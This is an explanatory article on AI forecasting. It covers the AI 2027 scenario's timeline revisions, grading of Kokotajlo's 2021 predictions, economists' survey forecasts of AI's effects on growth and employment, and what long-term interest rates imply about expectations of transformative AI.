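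Kokotajlo describes the method in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The writers began with the present, made their best guess about the near future, treated it as fact and guessed what would follow. They extended measured trends where they could and relied on judgement elsewhere. They also modelled a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. If AI makes research progress *k* times as fast, a year's worth of progress takes 12/*k* months.

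Writing a scenario step by step can reveal consequences that a single probability leaves out, such as how a government might react to the previous year's systems. But each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all 20 happen is about 12%. Kokotajlo does not claim that every detail will come true.

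### Criticisms and replies

The most disputed assumption was that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. Suppose the next doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take

7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in under six years, whether it starts at a minute or a day. If each doubling takes 15% less time, the total is 47 months. An assumption that short records can barely test thus shifts the date by almost two years.

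One argument for a time-horizon curve that bends upward is that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, would have no finite horizon. If such AI ever arrives, the line must turn upward at some point, but the argument does not show when. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement over the curve's shape leads to vastly different forecasts, and that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, corresponds to fully automated coding.

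They responded by adding forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the second method, which extrapolates the growth of the speed-up minus one. That quantity is 0.5 when engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, and doubles to 1 when they work twice as fast. The speed-up is closer to what the project is meant to predict, but measurements of it are uncertain.

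Early progress was also slower than the scenario predicted. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of the year, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. The following March, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was still little more than an hour. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the group had predicted. That figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the speed-up predicted for that point.

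### Later, then suddenly earlier

The project has repeatedly revised its dates, though not always for the same milestone. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
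|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI agents begin to automate AI research | 2027, in the scenario |
| About January 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the update's authors: likely in 2027 |

The April revision comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the November one comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

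Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), which is five months ahead of the scenario that had looked too fast at the start of the year.

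At 1.7 times, a year's progress takes about seven months. METR's range gives five to ten months. Outsiders can't narrow this down, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the estimate into a date. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated point to late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. These dates rely heavily on recent data from one company, so although they look consistent, they do not independently confirm each other.

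The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the project's own simulation. The analysts kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate and looked at when superhuman researchers appeared in them. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times by November. The method assumes that the simulation is correct and that the world took one of its unlikely paths. But a surprise that large is also evidence that the simulation, or METR's estimate, is wrong, so the February date deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

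### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay from 2021 that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an independent reader graded 35 predictions for the first three years:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
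| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The reader spent about an hour grading the predictions and relied mostly on intuition. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score. The result is still impressive for an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, goes through claims from the whole essay and finds that the technical ones mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Sorted by subject, Nardo's examples are:

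| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Chatbots learn to reason in written notes, then become agents | Right |
| Technical | The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Right |
| Technical | 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Right |
| Economic | By 2023, revenue can repay training runs costing over $100 million | Right |
| Cultural | Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Right |
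| Political | AI propaganda surges | Much less than predicted |
| Political | AI persuasion changes people's political views | Probably wrong, in Kokotajlo's view |
| Cultural | The internet splits into separate ideological networks | Wrong |
| Cultural | AI censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Not as predicted |

### Does the skill carry over?

Nardo argues that Kokotajlo and others did well by taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. But politics, the economy and culture will increasingly decide what happens with AI, and trend lines don't show whether the United States and China will negotiate or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash. "AI 2027", for example, forecast that China would centralise its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete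 independently.

The record supports this less strongly than Nardo's list suggests. The four misses from 2021 share the premise that AI would have great power over what people read and believe, so they are closer to one mistake than to four. The essay's economic claim was right. Revenue at the leading AI companies later reached about 80% of what "AI 2027" had predicted, better than the 65% for the scenario's measurable predictions overall.

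Technical forecasts also failed when there was no established trend to extend. The project first overestimated how much AI would speed up research and then, within a year, badly underestimated it. Accuracy seems to depend on whether a quantity has a long, steady record. Computing power and company revenue have one, but research speed-ups and Chinese government decisions do not.

The superforecasters in the IARPA tournament predicted political events such as changes of government with real skill, though mostly less than a year ahead. Their record is a reason to ask generalists how governments will respond to the next generation of AI. It is also a reason to be cautious when a scenario starts from a good technical trend but goes on to describe politics several years later.

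## Forecasts of AI's effect on growth and employment

Economists use models to estimate how AI will affect output and employment, because trends in AI's abilities do not measure these effects. Researchers also survey economists, other experts and forecasters. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over a decade.

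### From tasks to productivity

One of the lowest estimates comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. When AI makes some tasks a little cheaper, TFP rises by roughly

share of all tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

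Acemoglu estimated the share in two steps. Roughly 20% of US work, weighted by wages, consists of tasks that AI could take over or speed up. Research on computer vision suggested that AI would be worth its cost within ten years for about 23% of that work, which leaves 4.6% of all work. As for the saving, experiments on writing and customer support suggested that AI cuts labour costs by about 27%. Labour is only a little over half of the total cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. The gain over ten years is then

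0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66%, which is about 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

Each factor could plausibly be larger. Each row after the first changes one more factor and keeps the earlier changes. The values in those rows are illustrative.

| Change | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | TFP growth added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's values | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.07 points |
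| Count tasks that AI can do with supporting software | 50% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.16 points |
| AI becomes cheaper to use | 50% | 50% | 14.4% | 0.35 points |
| AI saves more on each task | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.61 points |
| Most exposed tasks become worth automating | 50% | 80% | 25% | 0.96 points |

Published estimates cover much the same range. According to Karger and colleagues, OECD economists estimated 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, starting from the tasks that GPT-4 could do with supporting software. Their range reflects different assumptions about adoption and how many tasks are worth automating.

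The OECD economists also allowed for a shift in spending that slows growth. As AI makes some goods cheaper, sectors that it barely affects make up a growing share of spending, so further gains from AI add less to overall growth. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost to growth to fade unless AI also automates the production of new ideas, which the task formula leaves out.

The number of jobs exposed to AI is a poor guide to how many will be lost. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and expose 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. Yet the bank expected AI to replace only 7% of US employment, complement 63% and leave the rest unaffected. Employment also depends on demand. If AI cuts the labour needed per unit of a service by a quarter and lower prices raise demand by a third, firms need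 as many workers as before (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1).

### What explosive growth requires

The task formula works for small changes. Models of explosive growth concern a much larger one, in which AI can replace human labour almost everywhere. A standard description of an economy is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is TFP. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because the new machines need workers and the population grows slowly. But if AI can do any job, companies can build more labour too. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Some of the extra output then pays for more research, which raises *A*, so output more than doubles and the next doubling comes sooner.

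Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind in 2023 and found that growth could accelerate without settling at a steady rate. Other authors discuss growth of about 30% a year. In one of Korinek's models, productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

A great deal depends on whether AI takes over all work or only most of it. Suppose AI does a share *s* of all work at no cost, the economy still needs every kind of task in the same proportions, and the freed workers move to the tasks that remain. If capital keeps pace, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*):

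| Share of work AI takes over | Output multiplied by | Growth added per year, if spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5 points |
| 90% | 10 | 12 points |
| 99% | 100 | 26 points |

Automating half of all work would therefore be an enormous change without producing explosive growth. The assumptions could be wrong. Consumers might switch to whatever AI makes cheaply, which would raise output further, or displaced workers might not find new jobs, which would lower it.

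Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations with GATE, the group's model of AI and the economy. When the modellers added bottlenecks such as labour market frictions and underinvestment in research, growth slowed less than they had expected. They are optimistic about growth but find it hard to justify high confidence that explosive growth is either impossible or certain.

### A survey with three versions of 2030

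Models show what follows from an assumption about AI, but not how likely the assumption is. Karger and colleagues asked the same people for both. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI company staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They call the company staff and policy researchers "AI experts", and these two groups plus the economists "all experts". The survey took about eight hours to complete.

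Each respondent estimated the probability that a panel of experts would choose each of three scenarios, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI's abilities at that time. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI handles about half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | AI handles almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
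| Research | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | AI-run labs with human assistants make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells | AI compresses years of research into months or days |
| Robots | They can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | They can do so in any US home as fast as most people | They can do household work and related repairs in any home in the world |
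| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The other groups gave the rapid scenario similar odds, with AI experts at 16%, superforecasters at 13% and the public at 18%. Before answering, respondents saw the results of an earlier panel, whose experts had expected about 48% of panellists to choose the moderate scenario and 22% the rapid one. Seeing those results may have made the groups' answers more similar.

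### Growth, work and wealth

Respondents next forecast the US economy, first overall and then assuming each scenario came true. These are the economists' median forecasts. Labour-force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over, outside the armed forces and institutions, who have a job or are looking for one. The wealth figures refer to the richest tenth of households.

| Outcome | Recent level | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
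|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth per year, 2045–2049 | | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Participation, 2050 | | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Share of wealth, 2030 | 71.2% | 73.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| Share of wealth, 2050 | | 75.0% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

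The figures for all experts are slightly different, mostly because AI experts expect faster growth:

| Outcome, all experts | Overall, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | Rapid, 2030 | Rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year over the preceding five years | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Participation | 61.1% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| Share of wealth | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The study's headline forecast of "around 4%" growth under rapid progress covers all experts. The economists forecast 3.5%, and the AI experts forecast 5.3%.

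Even the economists' overall growth forecast is optimistic compared with official ones. Of nine government and private forecasts for 2025–2029, eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%. The economists also expect total factor productivity (TFP) to grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030, compared with 1.0% recently. This 0.2-point increase is about three times what Acemoglu's estimate would add, although it may not all come from AI. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect TFP to grow by 2.0% a year, a 1-point increase that is near the top of Aghion and Bunel's range.

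The economists are far less certain about the rapid scenario than their medians alone show. Their typical 80% range is 1% to 7% for annual growth in 2045–2049 and 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation in 2050. When Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts, they found about a 14% probability that participation would be below 45%.

The study attributes the loss of about 10 million jobs to AI under rapid progress. Labour force participation was 62% in February 2026. By 2050 it falls by 7 points in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 points in the slow one, mostly because the population is ageing. The difference of 4.2 points, in a population of about 270 million, is about 11 million people, which the study rounds down. This is only a rough estimate of AI's effect, because worlds with fast and slow AI progress may differ in other ways too.

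Most of the people who leave work in these forecasts stop looking for it, so they do not count as unemployed. Economists forecast 6% unemployment in 2050 under rapid progress, and AI experts forecast 8%. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The economists expect labour's share of income to fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050 under rapid progress, but they expect the median household's income to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2023 dollars.

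Economists and the public disagree more about policy than about the economy. Most economists (72%) support retraining for displaced workers, but only 14% support a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Two people can disagree about growth because they expect different AI or because they expect different effects from the same AI. To separate these, Karger and colleagues applied to the scenarios the same rule that LEAP's analysts used to separate uncertainty from disagreement:

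Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y*|*S*)] + Var(E[*Y*|*S*])

Here *Y* is growth and *S* is the scenario. The first term is the average variance that remains once the scenario is known, and the second is the variance of expected growth across scenarios.

Suppose rapid progress has a 20% chance. Growth then averages 4% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and otherwise averages 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The first term is

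0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × 1² = 1.6

Expected growth is 2.4%, so the second term is

0.2 × (4 − 2.4)² + 0.8 × (2 − 2.4)² = 0.64

About 71% of the total variance of 2.24 would remain even if someone knew which scenario was coming.

Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one. They then split each term into people's own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. The results for economists, as shares of total variance, are:

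| Forecast | Uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Share of wealth, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Disagreement about growth in 2030 within a given AI scenario is about 50 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will happen. Karger and colleagues therefore trace the disagreement about growth to AI's economic effects rather than its progress. Cunningham had earlier compared published forecasts and reached the opposite view: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

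The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different people. Acemoglu assumes AI that helps with a small share of tasks, while models of explosive growth assume AI that can do nearly everything. Much of the gap between their results comes from this difference in assumptions, as Cunningham argues. The surveyed economists' views were closer together. Half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of between 7% and 20%, and on average they thought it would add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030.

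That small effect limits how much disagreement about AI can matter. The variance it contributes is roughly

(spread in the probability of rapid progress × extra growth under rapid progress)²

With a spread of 10 percentage points in the probability of rapid AI and one extra point of growth if it happens, this is (0.1 × 1)² = 0.01, or less than half a percent of the total variance of about 2.2. If respondents had expected rapid AI to add ten points, the same disagreement about its likelihood would contribute a hundred times as much. The 0.3% in the table is therefore small mostly because the economists expect rapid AI to add little growth.

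Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also leaves out some disagreement about AI, since economists varied more in how they split their probability between those two. But expected growth differs by only 0.6 points between them, so even a spread of 30 percentage points in that split would contribute about 1.5% of the variance, well below the 16.1% from disagreement within scenarios.

A bigger problem is that nearly two-thirds of the 16.1% comes from the combined slow and moderate scenario, where economists also disagree about trade, immigration and the next recession. Many of those disagreements have little to do with highly capable AI.

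The figures for 2050 are even harder to interpret, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. One economist wrote that the state of AI in 2030 has very little bearing on its state in 2050. Two people who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may therefore expect very different AI in the 2040s, and the method counts that difference as disagreement about economic effects.

### Do the rapid forecasts fit the scenario?

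The 2030 growth figures look low for a world in which machines surpass people at most tasks, largely because of the dates involved. Respondents forecast growth from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, while the scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so most of that growth would come before the most capable systems existed. An average of 3.3% can also hide much faster growth in later years. If growth in the first two years is 2%, the other three years must average 4.2%.

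The later forecasts are harder to reconcile with the scenario. Interpolating between the two periods, Karger and colleagues calculate a US economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 under rapid progress. At the 2% growth that economists expect under slow progress, it would be about $38.7 trillion, so rapid progress would make the economy 41% larger. By the formula for *s* above, AI would produce that increase by taking over 29% of all work, or about a third after allowing for the smaller workforce. People would still do about two-thirds of the work 20 years after machines could do most of it as cheaply and reliably.

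This isn't a contradiction, since regulation or customers' preferences could keep people in many jobs. But the median forecast requires either that most of AI's ability goes unused or that the remaining human tasks hold back the rest of the economy to an unusual degree. The forecasts for occupations are also puzzling. Economists expect about 20% of the labour force to work in business and analytical jobs in 2050 under the rapid-progress scenario, almost the same as today, even though AI outperforms software freelancers, paralegals and administrative workers in that scenario.

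The forecasts don't cover growth between 2030 and 2044, so they may miss part of AI's effect, such as a boom that ends before 2045. One economist gave a modest figure for the later period because they expected growth to fall once industries had widely adopted AI. If many respondents thought the same way, the interpolated figure of $54.7 trillion and the estimate that AI takes over a third of work are both too low.

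Some respondents probably did not accept the scenario as written. Karger and colleagues report that those who departed from its wording most often assumed faster progress on cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. They present this as evidence that people understood the scenarios in broadly the same way, but it also suggests that some people discounted the advances in robotics that AI would need to take over most physical work.

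Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster, criticises the results in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). In the same institute's LEAP survey in February 2026, Bayesian Investor gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. At that rate, the economy would be about 260 times as large by 2050, which by the same formula would require AI to take over more than 99% of work. Bayesian Investor suspects that many participants imagined AI progress stopping around 2030 and relied too heavily on historical growth rates.

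Bayesian Investor also doubts that the industry sample is representative. The organisers' list of AI company staff had 2,209 names before they removed duplicates, and only 30 people completed the survey. Those who expect the largest effects may have been the least willing to spend eight hours away from their work, which could bias the AI experts' figures but not the economists'. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. When Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, the growth forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress fell from 4.0% to 3.5%.

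### Why economists expect modest effects

In their written explanations, the economists most often cite slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity, and one economist noted that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electric power. Companies have to reorganise their work and train their staff before they benefit from a new technology, and official statistics capture little of that investment.

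Another economist expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies, because most companies can rent it over the internet without building anything. Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that the usual adoption models stop applying once AI can run new companies that compete with the old ones. Firms that are slow to reorganise would then lose their customers instead of delaying the whole economy. This objection is strong for the 2050 forecasts but weak for the 2030 ones, because few such companies could have grown large by 2030.

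Another common explanation, as Karger and colleagues summarise it, is that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that shortages of energy and chips could cap growth however capable AI becomes. These physical bottlenecks can easily hold growth down for several years. They are a less convincing explanation over 20 years, because high profits would attract investment in whatever was scarce. Growth also still accelerated in Epoch AI's model after bottlenecks were added.

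Economists also point to base rates. The United States has not had a decade of growth above 3.5% since 1992–2001, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The information technology boom of the late 1990s added only about 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth. This record is good evidence about technologies that help people with part of their work, but much weaker evidence about AI that could replace workers, because every economy in the record depended on a limited supply of human labour.

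Trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration and climate change also appear in many of the explanations. They help explain why overall growth forecasts are close to the historical average. But they would slow the economy whether AI progress is slow or rapid, so they can't explain why the economists expect so little difference between the two.

Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have anchored on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently, and that the sample may miss the most extreme views about AI. They also note that most respondents expected the obstacles to weaken AI's effect, though respondents disagreed about the size of that effect. That agreement deserves some weight for 2030, but for 2050 the respondents' wide ranges are a better guide than their medians.

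### AI progress since the survey closed

AI has advanced quickly since February 2026, most clearly in software. In November, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, well beyond the day-long jobs in the slow scenario. METR's tasks are tidier than those jobs, but AI has probably still passed that scenario's standard for software four years early.

The moderate scenario requires AI to handle almost all jobs of up to five days, or about 40 hours. If that means a 95% success rate, and success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, the 50% horizon would have to reach about 1,600 hours. That would happen in August 2028 at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or in April 2030 at a doubling time of seven months, both before the panel would judge the scenarios. The proofs of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are evidence that AI could also meet the scenario's requirements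 for research by then, although the scenarios emphasise laboratory work more than mathematics.

Robotics is the main reason for caution, because the scenarios cover both physical and cognitive abilities and the panel would have to weigh them together. Progress in software and mathematics is weak evidence of whether a robot will be able to work in an unfamiliar kitchen by 2030. The economists' 39% probability for slow progress now looks too high and their 14% for rapid progress too low, but these results don't give exact new probabilities.

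In February 2026, before the main survey closed, LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of it. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the main study. The higher figure may reflect a shift in opinion or the difference in participants. Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two samples' economic forecasts.

Higher odds of rapid AI progress need not change the growth forecast much. Weighting the economists' growth rates for 2045–2049 by their scenario probabilities gives about 2.6% a year. If the odds were instead 5% slow, 50% moderate and 45% rapid, the result would be 3.1%. But if growth under rapid progress were 14%, roughly the rate that would follow from AI taking over 90% of work in 20 years, the same change in the odds would raise expected growth from 4.1% to 7.8%.

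## What interest rates and share prices imply about AI

Prediction markets offer few contracts on the economy of the 2030s or 2040s, but investors bet on those decades whenever they trade shares or long-term bonds. The US government borrows for up to 30 years, and trillions of dollars are at stake. Anyone who foresaw a transformed economy could try to profit from it, so asset prices may contain forecasts about AI that no betting market offers. Those forecasts are hard to extract because bonds don't pay out on specific AI events, and many other things affect their prices.

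### Why rapid growth should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the most informative price is the long-term real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Savings become scarcer, so borrowers have to pay more for them. The textbook version is

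*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption per person. *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

If *γ* is 1 and *ρ* is 1%, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 11%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that causes growth above 30% a year. Under the same assumptions, expecting that much growth would put the real rate above 31%.

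Expected catastrophe also raises interest rates. People who may not be alive later have less reason to save, so an extinction risk of 1% a year adds about one percentage point to the rate of time preference, *ρ*. Studies of individuals support the link between expected survival and saving. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education. There is much less evidence about risks that a whole population shares.

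In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They thought either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

Faster expected growth does not always raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads to a treatment that adds 20 healthy years of life, people may want to save for it however rich they expect to be. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and rates in this way. A strong concern with status could also break it, because if everyone became richer equally, people would want an extra dollar as much as before.

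### What a modest probability adds

The formula treats growth as certain. Investors who think fast growth is possible but not certain would demand much less extra interest, because a bond is most valuable to them if growth stays slow and they need the money.

Suppose they give a probability *p* to growth of 10% a year for 30 years, and otherwise expect 2%. With *γ* at 1, the growth part of the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years is

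−(1/30) × ln[(1 − *p*) e^(−0.02 × 30) + *p* e^(−0.10 × 30)]

If the danger is instead extinction within 30 years, the yield rises by −ln(1 − *p*)/30.

| Probability | Extra yield if it rose in proportion to expected growth | Extra yield from possible fast growth | Extra yield from possible extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 1.6 points | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
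| 50% | 4.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.2 points | 5.7 points | 7.7 points |

Faster growth would hardly change the 20% row. Even with growth of 30% a year, the extra yield would stay below 0.75 percentage points, because the bond would already be almost worthless to people that rich. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of a transformation, but weak evidence that they put its probability below 20%.

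### How closely rates have followed growth

Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates with surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries and about 30 years. In countries whose governments issue inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected ten-year GDP growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample, where they calculated real rates by subtracting inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields, the difference was 0.19 points. When they compared changes over time instead of levels, the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53.

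The estimates consistently link higher expected growth to higher real interest rates, but growth expectations explained only 1% to 27% of the variation in rates. The data also contain nothing comparable to transformative AI, and Chow and colleagues excluded cases where expected growth jumped by more than half a percentage point between one survey and the next. If each extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by 0.53 points, eight extra points would raise it by about four, but that extrapolates far beyond the changes used to produce the estimate.

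### Yields in 2026

Basil Halperin, one of the paper's three authors, applied the argument to current rates in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). At the end of March the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thought this ruled out any strong expectation among investors of growth above 10% soon, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth.

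Yields then rose further, and by early October the ten-year US Treasury yield had reached 5.34% and the 30-year yield 5.69%, both the highest in about 24 years, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). These yields include compensation for inflation, but Chinn found in *Is It Real?* (2026) that most of the rise in the ten-year yield since February was in the real rate.

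AI can raise real rates even if no one expects explosive growth, because companies borrow heavily to build data centres. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that demand for capital from AI investment may be adding to pressure on global real rates. It also cites energy prices and worries about government debt as reasons for higher yields. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-dated yields to AI, mostly through its effect on growth expectations, and consider inflation and deficits more important.

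Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames deficits for rising long-term yields. When AI shares fell in early November over fears of tighter rules for data centres, long-term yields hardly moved. This is useful evidence against the idea that data-centre borrowing drives yields, but weaker evidence about growth expectations, because investors can become less optimistic about next year's data centres without changing their view of the 2040s. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, argues that yields are still low for an economy where incomes and spending are growing by about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation.

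Chow and colleagues respond to such complications by arguing that transformative AI would raise rates enough to outweigh all other influences. That is true only if investors are nearly certain that transformative AI is coming. The 30-year real rate was 2.75% in March. If ordinary causes justified a rate of 2%, the other 0.75 points are about what a 20% chance of extinction or explosive growth would add. If ordinary causes justified the full 2.75%, the implied chance is zero. Economists can't measure the ordinary level precisely enough to choose between the two.

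### Whether believers can move the price

Another objection is that too few investors expect transformative AI for their trades to move such a large market. Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are committing tens of billions of dollars because they expect it, but that is little compared with the stock of US government debt. They could borrow to make larger bets against bonds, but if yields fell first, their lenders could demand repayment. An investor who correctly predicted transformative AI in 2040 might be bankrupt by 2028. Investors who expect transformative AI may also prefer to buy shares in AI companies, in which case their views would barely affect bond yields.

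Traders who bet on a catastrophe can profit before it happens, although some critics doubt that anyone would make such a bet because nobody could spend the winnings. If other investors come to share the traders' fears and the yield on a 30-year bond with a single payment rises by three percentage points, the bond's price falls by 59% (1 − e^(−0.03 × 30)). Anyone who had bet against the bond could spend the profit years before the expected disaster. This works only if other investors change their minds in time, so interest rates are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster that most people would not see coming.

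### Bond yields around model releases

Event studies measure changes in yields around news about AI, so they don't require an estimate of the ordinary level of yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) originally covered model releases from 2023 and 2024. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

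Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower through the six weeks after the release. The decline started 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

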